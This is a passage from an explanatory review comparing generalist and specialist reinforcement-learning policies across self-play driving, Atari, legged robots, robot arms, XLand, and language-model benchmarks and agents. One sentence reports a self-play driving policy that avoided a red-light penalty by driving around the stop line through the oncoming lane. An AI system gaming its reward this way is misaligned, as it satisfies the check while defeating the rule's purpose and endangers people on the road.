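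Most driving is routine, and the critic soon predicts its outcome almost perfectly. The training program therefore discards up to 80% of the data and keeps the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected, which concentrates training on hard moments rather than hard scenarios.

The researchers tested the finished policy on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres with staged incidents, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from real recordings. The policy beat the best specialist developed for each benchmark.

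This is strong evidence for a generalist, especially because the benchmarks define good driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another car, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it. But the CARLA result is a weaker test of transfer than the others, because Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. *CaRL* (2025) points out that the GPUDrive policy, by contrast, was not tested on Waymax or compared with methods other than reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to judge.

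The researchers report that the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents in Gigaflow's own simulator, where the other drivers were copies of the same policy. On Waymax, where the other drivers were not copies, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. At eight or nine seconds per scene, that is about 100 hours of driving, or roughly one collision every half hour. The researchers say most of these collisions were unavoidable for any driver.

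### Scenarios that no policy can solve

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 collisions. In 41.7% of them, the car was already touching something, usually a pedestrian, when the scene began. In another 55.6%, a simulated vehicle made the collision unavoidable, for example by swerving straight into the car. Only five collisions (2.7%) were avoidable and the policy's fault, or about one every 20 hours of driving. The researchers examined the 15 collisions on nuPlan the same way and did not blame the policy for any of them.

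Some of these scenarios are clearly unsolvable because the collision has already happened when they start. It is harder to judge whether a car could have avoided a swerving vehicle, and the researchers were judging their own policy. They published videos of every reported infraction, so others can check their judgments.

Inspecting only the failures also biases the score upward, because testers excuse some failures but don't look for successes that came from luck or a simulator fault. It is safer to remove unsolvable scenarios before the test, for example by checking whether another policy can solve each one.

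Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, provide a check by a different team. They trained two policies in a similar way to Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. On Waymax, their better policy collided in 2.20% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow's. They looked at 56 failures and sorted them by cause:

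| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| A vehicle appeared in front of the car or inside it | 20% |
| The car drove too close to the edge of the road and hit it | 18% |
| The car turned away from the edge too sharply and its rear end hit it | 14% |
| A vehicle ahead or to the side braked and the car hit it | 14% |
| The car left too little room when passing | 13% |
| The car moved into another vehicle's lane | 11% |
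| Other | 10% |

About 11 of the 56 failures may have been unavoidable. The policy might have time to brake for a car that appears a few metres ahead, but not for one that appears inside its own car. If the 56 were a random sample, the share of such failures could be anywhere from about 11% to 32%. Most of the others look like driving errors, so faulty scenarios explain only a small part of this policy's failures. They explain a larger part of Gigaflow's failures, probably because a better policy has fewer avoidable failures left.

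Sisask and colleagues also report that a car repeating the human driver's recorded path collides in 0.61% of scenes, more often than Gigaflow's policy. The replayed car can't react to the other cars, which no longer follow their recorded paths, so its collision rate is not a limit on what a policy can achieve.

The replayed car also leaves the road in 0.32% of scenes, and the other cars can't be the cause. Either the human driver touched the edge of the road, or the map or the car's recorded position is slightly wrong. So the assumption that every car can reach its goal without leaving the road may be false in a few scenes. The rate is about the same as in Cornelisse and colleagues' test, where 0.31% of cars left the road, although the two simulators may measure this differently.

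A benchmark's rules can be faulty too. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute 33% of their policy's infractions in CARLA to gridlock among the simulator's own cars, and 16% to imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations and estimate that 84% came from a mismatch between their training rules and CARLA's. Their training penalised a car for touching the stop line during a red light, while CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection when the light changes.

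The policy caused the other 16%. The stop line covers only the lane entering the intersection, so the policy had learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

### Driving among strangers

In self-play, a policy can develop habits that work only with copies of itself, as happened with the Go programs that lost to a much weaker adversary. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenarios in which one car approaches on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scenario. The two copies had their own way of deciding who goes first, which had little to do with the traffic rules. A human driver on the side road would probably wait for the main-road car, so both might stop.

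*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) measured how much this matters. Cornelisse is a co-author, so the criticism comes partly from people who build such policies. The paper first looked at Val14, a widely used set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes. A simple planner called PDM follows its lane, tries 15 plans at different speeds and picks the best one that avoids a collision. It scored 92.13 out of 100, even though it can't change lanes. A self-play policy scored 67.24, partly because it drove uncomfortably.

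A high score on Val14 is therefore weak evidence that a policy can deal with other drivers. This also applies to Gigaflow's nuPlan result, which came from a test with the same number of scenes.

The researchers then made their own benchmark, BehaviorBench, from the Waymo data. One set has the 1,000 scenes that require the most interaction, such as merges and turns across traffic, and another has 1,000 random scenes. A car scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100, depending on how comfortably it drives and how well it keeps to its lane. The other cars follow one of eight traffic models. These are the results on the interactive scenes:

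| Who drives the other cars | Self-play policy | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.1 |
| Aggressive drivers | 58.4 | 34.0 |
| Normal drivers | 54.1 | 29.6 |
| A mix of aggressive, normal and cautious drivers | 51.5 | 24.6 |
| A model that imitates human driving | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| IDM, a simple rule for following the car ahead | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| Cautious drivers | 44.3 | 16.5 |
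| Replayed human recordings | 38.8 | 20.6 |

The self-play policy scored highest among copies of itself and lowest among replayed humans, who can't react to it. PDM's scores also vary with the traffic, although it did not learn from any, so some kinds of traffic are probably harder. A car can lose points on a drive without any failures, so these scores are not success rates.

The collision figures are clearer evidence that the policy had overfitted to its training partners. It caused about ten times as many collisions among IDM cars as among its own copies, and this did not steadily improve over 100 billion steps. Among its copies, it caused almost no collisions at any point in training, so a test that used only self-play traffic would have missed almost all of this problem.

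On the random scenes the ranking reversed, and PDM beat the self-play policy with all eight kinds of traffic. PDM's caution works well in routine driving but fails when PDM has to negotiate. Distelzweig and colleagues therefore built a hybrid that uses PDM by default and switches to the self-play policy when all of PDM's plans would fail. On the interactive scenes, the hybrid beat the self-play policy with seven of the eight kinds of traffic.

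They consider Gigaflow's varied reward weights a promising solution, but one that takes a lot of computation. Sisask and colleagues used the same idea with much less training and a network a tenth of the size. Their policy scored only about 30 on CARLA's test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They also changed the maps and parts of the reward, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to scale.

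### Changing one thing on a familiar route

A policy may do worse on new scenarios because they are harder or because they are unfamiliar. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) separates these explanations with 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other changes one thing about it. For example, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, or a construction site has no warning sign.

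On average, the seven learned driving models tested had success rates 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the standard ones. PlanT 2.0, the best model on the standard routes, fell from 85% to 58%, a relative drop of 31.8%. A rule-based planner with full information about the scene solved 97.0% of the standard routes and 95.3% of the changed ones. The researchers had extended this planner to handle the new scenarios, so its results show that the changed routes are solvable, but not that it generalises better than the learned models.

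Some of the failures are easy to interpret. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, but at construction sites its score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the big warning sign. It had apparently learned to steer around cones rather than any obstacle in the lane. When a wall with a picture of a road on it blocked the way, the four best models nearly all drove into it. The models did much better when the change was irrelevant, such as a construction site in a neighbouring lane.

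Gerstenecker and colleagues don't describe any of the seven models as trained by reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how a self-play policy like Gigaflow's would do on these routes. But the paired design would work for any policy and would give a more precise answer than the 13 scenes with goals behind the cars.

### Attempts at repair in autumn 2026

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with a self-play policy that had trained for 100 billion steps and, like Gigaflow's, could drive in different styles. On BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, it completed 68.4% of its tasks and ran out of time in 23.1%. In many of the timeouts, it kept giving way or got stuck facing another car. More self-play hardly helped, because the policy mostly repeated the same behaviour.

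Their method works as follows:

1. When a car fails a task in training, go back to a saved moment before the critic's prediction fell too far.
2. Retry the task from there in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive.
3. Keep the best retry that reaches the goal, as long as it does not cause a new or earlier accident for any other vehicle.
4. Run it again with new random numbers, and discard it if it fails.
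5. Train the policy to drive like this in its normal style.

This resembles using specialists to teach a generalist, except that here the specialists are other driving styles of the same policy. Both methods in the table below had one billion steps of extra training each.

| | Starting policy | More self-play | CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on interactive scenes | 58.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 |
| Score on random scenes | 66.8 | 68.2 | 75.9 |
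| Timeouts repaired (interactive) | | 4.9% | 45.9% |
| Earlier successes kept (interactive) | | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| At-fault collisions (interactive) | 3.75% | 2.17% | 2.57% |

CounterPlay raised the share of completed interactive tasks from about 68% to 79%. But it also failed about 5% of the tasks that the starting policy had completed, or about one in 30 of all tasks. More self-play training caused nearly as many of these failures.

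Wei and colleagues also tried choosing training scenes by learnability, which favours scenes the policy sometimes solves. The resulting policy scored 58.8 on the interactive scenes, hardly better than ordinary self-play. If the policy makes the same mistake every time, extra training on scenes it sometimes solves may not help much.

Part of the problem was that the policy drove too cautiously. Setting the original policy to its aggressive style, with no further training, raised its score to 69.9, higher than CounterPlay's score in its normal style, but also raised the at-fault collision rate to 4.38%. In the aggressive style, CounterPlay scored 73.6 with a collision rate of 1.92%. The researchers tested the method on only one starting policy.

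In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) changed self-play by giving half of the cars in each training episode extra reward for making nearby cars' networks more uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the network five times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. The other half of the cars got only the ordinary driving reward, so they learned to cope with confusing neighbours.

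On 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes, the score rose from 99.29% for standard self-play to 99.41%. The gains were larger on two other driving datasets, from 97.97% to 99.12% on nuPlan and from 78.03% to 82.39% on Argoverse 2. The Argoverse maps have no proper road edges, and the researchers' approximation counts some legal turns as leaving the road, which inflates the off-road rates for every method on that dataset. The researchers still consider the scores reliable for comparison.

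On the Waymo scenes, the collision rate also rose, from 1.92% to 2.25%, and more cars left the road. The researchers define the score as the percentage of cars that reach the goal without a collision. If 2.25% collided, the score could be at most 97.75%, so the score and the collision rate can't be percentages of the same total. This makes it hard to tell whether the new policy is safer in familiar traffic or only better at reaching its goals.

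The uncertainty measure may help testers find failures. In the tenth of cases with the highest uncertainty, 14.96% of cars collided, left the road or failed to finish. A tester could run those cases first, as with the predictor for the humanoid robot. But low uncertainty does not mean that a car is safe, because about one car in a hundred failed even in the tenth of cases with the lowest uncertainty.

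## Do performance on single tasks and general skill come apart?

The driving policies in the previous section handled thousands of scenes, but their task was always to reach a place without an accident. It is less clear whether a policy that is good at one task will be good at others. The question has at least three versions:

- Can one policy match specialists on their own tasks?
- Does training on many tasks help with tasks the policy has never met?
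- Do systems with high scores on one task tend to have high scores on others?

One policy trained on many tasks often performs nearly as well as policies trained on just one, and occasionally better. Training on many tasks helps with new tasks mainly when they resemble the training tasks. Language models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others, but this doesn't show that any single model uses the same skill for different tasks.

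### Beating people at 57 Atari games

Researchers usually report Atari results as a *human-normalised score*:

$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random player's score}}$$

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and the human benchmark is 100%. By 2020 the best agents averaged several thousand per cent over a standard set of 57 games, but each fell short of the human benchmark on some games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57.

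| | MuZero | R2D2 (bandit) | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5,662% | 5,462% | 4,766% |
| Median score | 2,382% | 2,358% | 1,933% |
| Mean, with each game capped at 100% | 89.9% | 96.9% | 100% |
| 5th percentile of games | 0.03% | 93% | 117% |
| Games above the human benchmark | 51 | 54 | 57 |

Agent57 has the lowest mean and median of these three. MuZero scored 27,469% on Beam Rider, which alone added about 482 points to its mean. It did no better than random play on Venture, but reaching human level there would have added less than 2 points. Capping each game's score at 100% removes this imbalance, because an agent can then reach a mean of 100% only by matching the human benchmark on every game.

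The games that earlier agents failed have features that make them hard to learn. In Skiing, the agent gets its reward only at the end of the run, so it needs a discount factor very close to 1 to connect the result with a gate it missed early on. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the older agent R2D2 beat the human score in Skiing but became unstable over the full set of games. Agent57 learns 32 policies with different discount factors and amounts of exploration, and a simple selection rule favours whichever earns the most in the current game. It passed the human score in 51 other games within the first 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to do so in Skiing.

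Agent57 trains a new network from scratch for each of the 57 games, as is usual on this benchmark. As with Procgen, the result is a separate specialist for each game rather than one policy for all of them.

A score above the human benchmark also doesn't mean that every training run did well. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's score on Berzerk as 31,565, with a spread of 34,278. The paper's own agent, MEME, needs far less experience than Agent57. Of the first twelve games in alphabetical order, MEME after 1 billion frames scored higher than Agent57 after 90 billion on six and lower on the other six.

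### One robot or three specialists

In *Barkour*, Caluwaerts, Iscen and colleagues (2023) tested whether one network could replace several. They built an obstacle course for four-legged robots, modelled on dog agility competitions. The robot weaves between poles, climbs over an A-frame with 30-degree slopes, and jumps across a board half a metre long. It starts with a score of 1, and loses 0.1 for each obstacle it fails and 0.01 for each full second beyond 10.64 seconds.

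The researchers trained three specialist policies in simulation, for walking, climbing and jumping, and wrote a controller to switch between them. They also trained a single policy on all three kinds of terrain, with half its data from slopes. On the real robot, this policy managed the weave poles but could not climb the A-frame or make the jump.

One explanation is that the skills interfere when they share a network (see the section on obstacles to a single policy). But the joint policy also trained on every terrain with the walking specialist's reward, so the reward may be part of the cause. The jumping specialist is also an unreliable baseline, since it cleared the board in only 38% of trials, whereas the climbing specialist succeeded every time.

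Caluwaerts and colleagues made a much better generalist by instead training one transformer network to imitate the specialists, using 17,636 recorded episodes of them in simulation.

| | Mean score | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Three specialists with a controller (71 runs) | 0.77 | 24.6 s |
| One transformer (19 runs) | 0.73 | 25.8 s |
| Small dogs | 1.00 | 9.0 s |

The difference of 0.04 is probably not just chance, but it equals only four seconds, or less than half an obstacle. The controller signaled to the specialists which obstacle was coming, while the transformer had to infer this from the terrain, which may partly explain the difference. The transformer moved more smoothly from one obstacle to the next. When the researchers rearranged the course, it climbed the A-frame from the opposite end and made the jump in a new place, given only new waypoints.

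So one network could do nearly everything the three specialists did, although joint reinforcement learning had not found such a policy. Jia and colleagues' results on Procgen were similar. But we can't tell from the transformer's mean score alone how often it made the jump. In 40 of the specialists' 71 runs, the robot touched the jump board, and those runs scored about 0.73, the same as the transformer's mean.

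Specialists can also be bad at handing over from one task to the next, which tests on single tasks will not reveal. Training rewards each specialist for its own part of the course, not for leaving the robot in a good position for the next part. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measured this in small grid worlds where an episode has several phases. In one world, where the agent can end a phase in a trap it can't escape, separate policies for each phase earned 0.080 less reward than a shared policy. When each phase instead started from a common set of reachable positions, the separate policies earned 0.006 more, so their earlier deficit came only from the handovers.

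In the same experiments, separate policies did better than a shared one in a world with two very different phases and worse in a world where the phases were alike, which suggests that specialists are worth having when the phases differ greatly.

### Recent generalists

Many researchers still treat the results of specialists, agents each trained on a single task, as the upper bound for multi-task agents. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* (2025), for example, does this on the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, where its specialists averaged 93% on a set of 10 tasks and 72% on a set of 50.

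That is a convention, not a mathematical limit, since a generalist can learn something from one task that helps with another. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes what seems to be such a case. Four specialist language models, each trained on a different kind of reasoning puzzle, served as teachers for one student model trained on all four kinds. The student surpassed the matching specialist on every task. With a standard method that trains the student to copy its teachers, it quickly came close to the specialists' average and then stopped improving.

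For each task, the new method instead calculates how the student's own successes and failures would update its network, then keeps only the part of that update that points in the direction the teacher's network moved during training. The researchers suggest that this reduces interference between tasks. But the method is designed for students that surpass weaker teachers, so the result does not show that the generalist would beat the best specialist one could train. The generalist also learned from four specialists that were already trained.

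In control tasks, larger networks have made joint training more practical. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained agents on multi-task benchmarks with more than 280 tasks in total, using large critics that receive a learned code for each task, and they report better results than earlier multi-task methods. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) trained a single agent on 200 control tasks, first from demonstrations and then through practice on all the tasks together. It outperformed the other methods they tried. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can train one network on hundreds of tasks, but because they are averages, they are weaker evidence about any particular task.

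The most direct comparison for robots comes from Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They started with a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. In a simulated home, it had to grasp and lift an object, such as a ladle or a box. A task here is one object in one scene, and the pretrained policy succeeded about 30% of the time on the training tasks. The researchers then let it practise on between 1 and 144 tasks, with three ways of learning from the practice:

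- *Filtered fine-tuning* trains the policy to imitate its own successful attempts.
- *Best-of-N* leaves the policy unchanged. It draws 32 candidate actions from the policy, and a trained critic picks the one with the highest predicted return.
- *OGPO* uses a critic to retrain the policy itself, so that it produces actions with higher predicted returns.

All three methods raised the success rate on the tasks used for training. OGPO did best, beating filtered fine-tuning by 53 percentage points after training on a single task and by 43 to 50 points after training on several.

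On average, policies trained on a single task did slightly better on it than policies trained on many tasks did on theirs. This comparison is loose because the single-task runs used one box task or one spatula task, while the multi-task results are averages over up to 144 tasks. The advantage of single-task training was larger on LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks that differ much more from one another. With 64 LIBERO tasks, Best-of-N barely improved on the pretrained policy.

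However, one joint Best-of-N run on 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer gradient steps than 16 separate runs to achieve a similar improvement with the same amount of practice data. For a developer with many tasks, a slightly worse generalist may therefore be the better choice, unless the small loss in the average comes from a few tasks that matter a lot.

### New objects, new scenes and new tasks

Korniak and colleagues also tested the policies on tasks they had not been trained on. Training on a single task gave at most modest gains in new scenes and made the policy worse with new objects. But as the number of training tasks grew, the two methods that use a critic raised success rates above those of the pretrained policy, by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes with familiar objects and by up to 39 points with new objects.

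The kind of variety mattered as well as the amount. Training with more objects, each in one scene, improved results both with new objects and in new scenes. Training with one object in up to 16 scenes helped in new scenes but hardly at all with new objects, probably because a new object may need a different grip, while a new scene mostly changes the camera image.

Some gains also depended on similarity between objects. When Best-of-N trained on a single object, it transferred better to objects of a similar shape, such as from boxes to bowls or from spatulas to knives. Its success rate on wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks, adding bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers.

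OGPO had the better average, but its success rate with the wine bottles was 9% after 64 tasks and 12% after 144, well below the pretrained policy's. Retraining had evidently damaged an ability the policy already had. A developer who looked only at the average over the six new objects would see a large improvement and miss this decline.

On LIBERO, practice on up to 64 tasks did not help with unseen tasks. The unseen tasks often differ in setup, movements and goal, so there may have been little to carry over. Filtered fine-tuning made the policy considerably worse at them, while Best-of-N did little harm. All these experiments took place in simulation.

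The Kinetix simulator, which appeared earlier in experiments on training stability, provides a much wider range of tasks. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) used it to generate tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles. In every puzzle, the agent must make the green shape touch the blue one without touching a red one. But the agent may control a different machine each time, such as a walking robot, a gripper, a rocket or a pinball machine. It can see everything in the scene, so in principle one policy could solve every puzzle perfectly.

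The researchers trained the agent on random puzzles for 5 billion steps, then tested it on levels that people had designed by hand. It solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones. On the large levels it improved slowly and unevenly, possibly because large random puzzles are more often unsolvable, and the agent learns nothing from those that are. Beukman and colleagues have since trained agents in Kinetix for longer and found that they can keep improving far beyond 5 billion steps.

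The agent had never seen the hand-made levels, but the random generator could in principle have produced them. Testing on them is therefore closer to interpolation than to extrapolation, as the first section uses those terms, although there are so many possible levels that few training levels may resemble them.

Matthews and colleagues also took the general agent, which they had trained on random puzzles, and trained it further on one difficult level at a time. It learned much faster than an agent trained from scratch, and it solved some levels on which that agent made no progress. So broad training can make it easier to produce a specialist, even for a task the generalist can't yet do.

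An older benchmark, Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues' *Avalon* (2022), supports the same conclusion. Its agents look for food in generated 3D worlds. Agents trained on one task at a time could not learn to climb, descend or avoid predators, but agents trained on many tasks partly learned all three. Agents trained only on 16 basic tasks also did at least as well on four tasks that combine several skills as agents that had practised those four. This second result is weak evidence of general skill, because the best agent reached only about 4% of human performance on the combined tasks.

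### Why XLand reported percentiles

A high average is harder to interpret when it covers thousands of different tasks. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, which uses XLand, a family of 3D games for up to three players. Each goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and the agent earns 1 point for every time step on which its goal is met.

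The highest possible score differs greatly between games, so a plain average gives too much weight to games with high scores. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each score by an estimate of the best achievable score for that game. They argue that an average over many tasks still hides failures on a small fraction of them. The worst score isn't a useful measure either, because some of the games turned out to be impossible.

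Instead, they sorted the games by the agent's normalised score and reported percentiles from 0 to 50. They counted agent $\pi$ as at least as good as agent $\pi'$ only if

$$\mathrm{perc}_k(\pi) \ge \mathrm{perc}_k(\pi') \quad \text{for every } k \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 50$$

where $\mathrm{perc}_k$ is the score at the $k$-th percentile. Leaving out the upper half means that an agent gets no credit for being brilliant at a minority of games. Two agents can also be impossible to rank, if one is better at the 10th percentile and the other at the median.

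Training went through five generations, each learning partly from the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, the aim was to get at least some reward in as many games as possible.

| Result on held-out test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

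The share of tasks on which the agent earned any reward hardly changed between generations 2 and 5, while the 10th percentile more than tripled. Earning any reward is a very low standard, because an agent meets it by satisfying its goal for a single time step out of 900. The median can exceed 100% because the researchers estimated the best achievable score from agents they had already trained, and the final agent beat that estimate.

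Stooke and colleagues examined the 5% of tasks where the agent earned no reward and concluded that all of them were impossible. Some, for example, required the agent to make its opponent hold an object. The conclusion is probably right, but they looked for impossible tasks only among the failures, as happened with the unavoidable collisions in the driving tests.

The agent also played games it had never encountered in training, such as Capture the Flag and Hide and Seek. On 42 hand-made tasks, its average return was 585 out of a possible 900. Its broad ability depended on the choice of training tasks. When the researchers picked tasks at random instead of adapting them to the agent's progress, performance fell by about 65%.

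Percentiles also miss how badly an agent does on its worst games. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a later project in XLand, usually reports the 20th percentile. A value of 0.5 means the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80% of the games, but doesn't show how low it scores on the other 20%. CVaR at 20% would average the scores on those games.

### When benchmark scores rise together

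So far we have looked at what happens when one policy trains on several tasks. A separate line of research compares many finished systems and asks whether those that do well on one test also do well on others. Psychologists have long asked the same about people, whose scores on different mental tests tend to be positively correlated. They summarise this pattern with a *general factor*. For system $i$ and test $j$, the simplest version is

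$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + u_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the system's score on the test, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across systems, and $g_i$ is the system's general factor, on the same scale. The *loading* $\lambda_j$ measures how closely scores on the test follow the general factor, and $u_{ij}$ is the part of the score that the general factor doesn't explain.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They found that scores on the different tests were positively correlated, and identified a strong general factor and a narrower factor for specialised knowledge combined with reading and writing. Models with more parameters tended to rank higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns.

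In a related analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI (2025) also found that the main difference between models was general, with scores on nearly all benchmarks rising together. The next most important difference separated models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. "Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models, which were the clearest examples of the agentic profile.

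Even when the general factor is strong, a model with high general skill can still score below average on some tests. Suppose every test has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, and the unexplained parts are independent and normally distributed. Any two tests then have a correlation of 0.64, and the general factor explains 64% of the variance in each. A model one standard deviation above average on the general factor has a 9% chance of scoring below average on any given test, and about a two in three chance of doing so on at least one of 12 tests.

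Each benchmark score is itself an average over many questions, so the general factor can't reveal failures inside a benchmark either.

### Bigger models are better at many things

Correlation between models can also mislead if they differ in size or in the amount of training. In this invented example, a developer builds two models at each of three sizes and gives one of each pair extra training in mathematics and the other extra training in programming:

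| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Small, extra mathematics | 25 | 15 |
| Small, extra programming | 15 | 25 |
| Medium, extra mathematics | 55 | 45 |
| Medium, extra programming | 45 | 55 |
| Large, extra mathematics | 85 | 75 |
| Large, extra programming | 75 | 85 |

Across all six models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.92. It is high because model size affects the scores much more than the extra training does. At any one size, a model that is 10 points better at mathematics is exactly 10 points worse at programming. The overall correlation is therefore not strong evidence of a shared skill, since a large model could get both high scores with two separate sets of weights, one for each subject.

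A factor analysis can also miss a real skill, because it detects only what differs between models. If every model in a sample had the same basic skill and relied on it in every test, that skill would not show up as a factor. Many of the models on public leaderboards are variants of the same few base models, so a sample of several hundred may contain far fewer independent cases.

To find out whether a policy uses a shared skill for two tasks, a researcher has to change the policy's training on one task and measure the effect on the other. Korniak and colleagues did this by training on a spatula and testing on a knife. It would also help to compare models that have the same size and training budget but were trained on different mixtures of tasks.

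Atari agents that did better on some games did not always do better on others. The agent NGU was designed for games where the player must explore for a long time before earning any reward, and it did well at several of them. In Surround, however, it did about as badly as a random player, although R2D2, the agent it was built on, had reached the best possible score. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues traced the failure to NGU's use of a single network to predict both the game's reward and the agent's exploration bonus. With separate networks for the two predictions, the score in Surround became nearly optimal, so the apparent trade-off between the two kinds of game was at least partly due to a design flaw.

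### A lasting trade-off, or small networks and narrow training?

Some evidence suggests that specialists will always have an advantage. With a fixed budget, a policy that trains on 100 tasks gets a hundredth as much practice on each as a specialist would. In Korniak and colleagues' experiments, specialists were slightly ahead even though the generalist started from a large pretrained network. The specialists' lead was larger on LIBERO, where the tasks had less in common.

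Training hard on some tasks can also reduce ability on others. Korniak and colleagues compared filtered fine-tuning of the whole network with filtered fine-tuning of only the part that produces movements. Tuning the whole network raised success rates by over 12 percentage points more on training tasks and in new scenes. But with new objects, its success rate fell 10.6 points below the pretrained policy's, compared with 2.2 points when only the movement part was tuned.

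Other evidence suggests that the specialists' lead comes from the size of the networks and how researchers trained them. In theory, a large enough network that can recognise its task can match the best specialist on every task. In *Barkour*, a simple feed-forward network did substantially worse than a transformer trained on the same recordings, and larger transformers did better than small ones. In driving, the policy that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained on a huge variety of simulated traffic beat the best specialist on all three benchmarks.

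The effects of network design don't always carry over between domains, though. Korniak and colleagues found that a better critic architecture added more than 10 percentage points, but that critics that predict a distribution of returns performed poorly with many tasks. Yet Nauman and colleagues had built their successful multi-task agents around such critics.

The evidence seems to favour the second explanation for tasks that share a lot, such as lifting different objects or driving in different cities, but it is much less clear for very different tasks. Even if a large enough network would remove the trade-off, it may be too slow for a robot that has to choose its next movement 50 times a second. Caluwaerts and colleagues note that this requirement limits the size of the network they can use, so a small specialist may remain the better option for such robots.

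Korniak and colleagues varied the number of tasks from 1 to 144 but always started from the same pretrained policy, so we can't tell from their results whether a larger policy would have matched the specialists. A clearer test would increase the network size and the amount of training per task separately, and check whether the specialists' lead shrinks on every task or only on average.

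## Do language-model agents show the same gap between average score and reliability?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, also learn partly by reinforcement learning. Companies now use them as agents that issue refunds, change bookings and edit databases. Researchers have run many of these agents several times on the same task, which helps separate tasks an agent always fails from those it sometimes fails.

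### Training on problems with checkable answers

A language model first learns to predict text. In a later stage, it gets a problem and writes an answer, and a program checks whether it is correct. The text so far is the observation, the next word or piece of a word is the action, and the return is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each problem is a scenario. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains models on 7,473 maths problems from the GSM8K dataset.

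A scenario is more complicated if the agent uses software tools, and may include a database, company rules and a customer who explains the request bit by bit. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) treats such a task as a partially observed decision problem, like the two-door problem.

A common training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used groups of five. If all five answers are correct, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem half the time produces a group with both right and wrong answers 94% of the time, but one that solves it 99% of the time does so only 5% of the time. Like Sampling for Learnability, GRPO therefore does little to fix failures that are already rare.

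### One success or eight in a row

Let $p_i$ be an agent's success rate on task $i$, and $T$ the number of tasks. *Pass@1* is the ordinary average success rate. *Pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts at the same task, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all $k$ succeed, each averaged over tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i^{\,k}$$

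Here are two invented agents with the same average:

| | Agent with 90% success on every task | Agent that always solves 90% of tasks and never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Pass^2 | 81% | 90% |
| Pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

Pass@k is the relevant measure when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, for example by running tests on eight versions of a program. Pass^k is more relevant when every attempt has consequences, such as a refund.

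Pass^8 measures success on repeated attempts at one task, though. If eight customers bring different requests chosen at random, both agents have a 43% chance of serving all eight correctly. The second agent's advantage is that a company can find out which tasks it fails and give those to staff.

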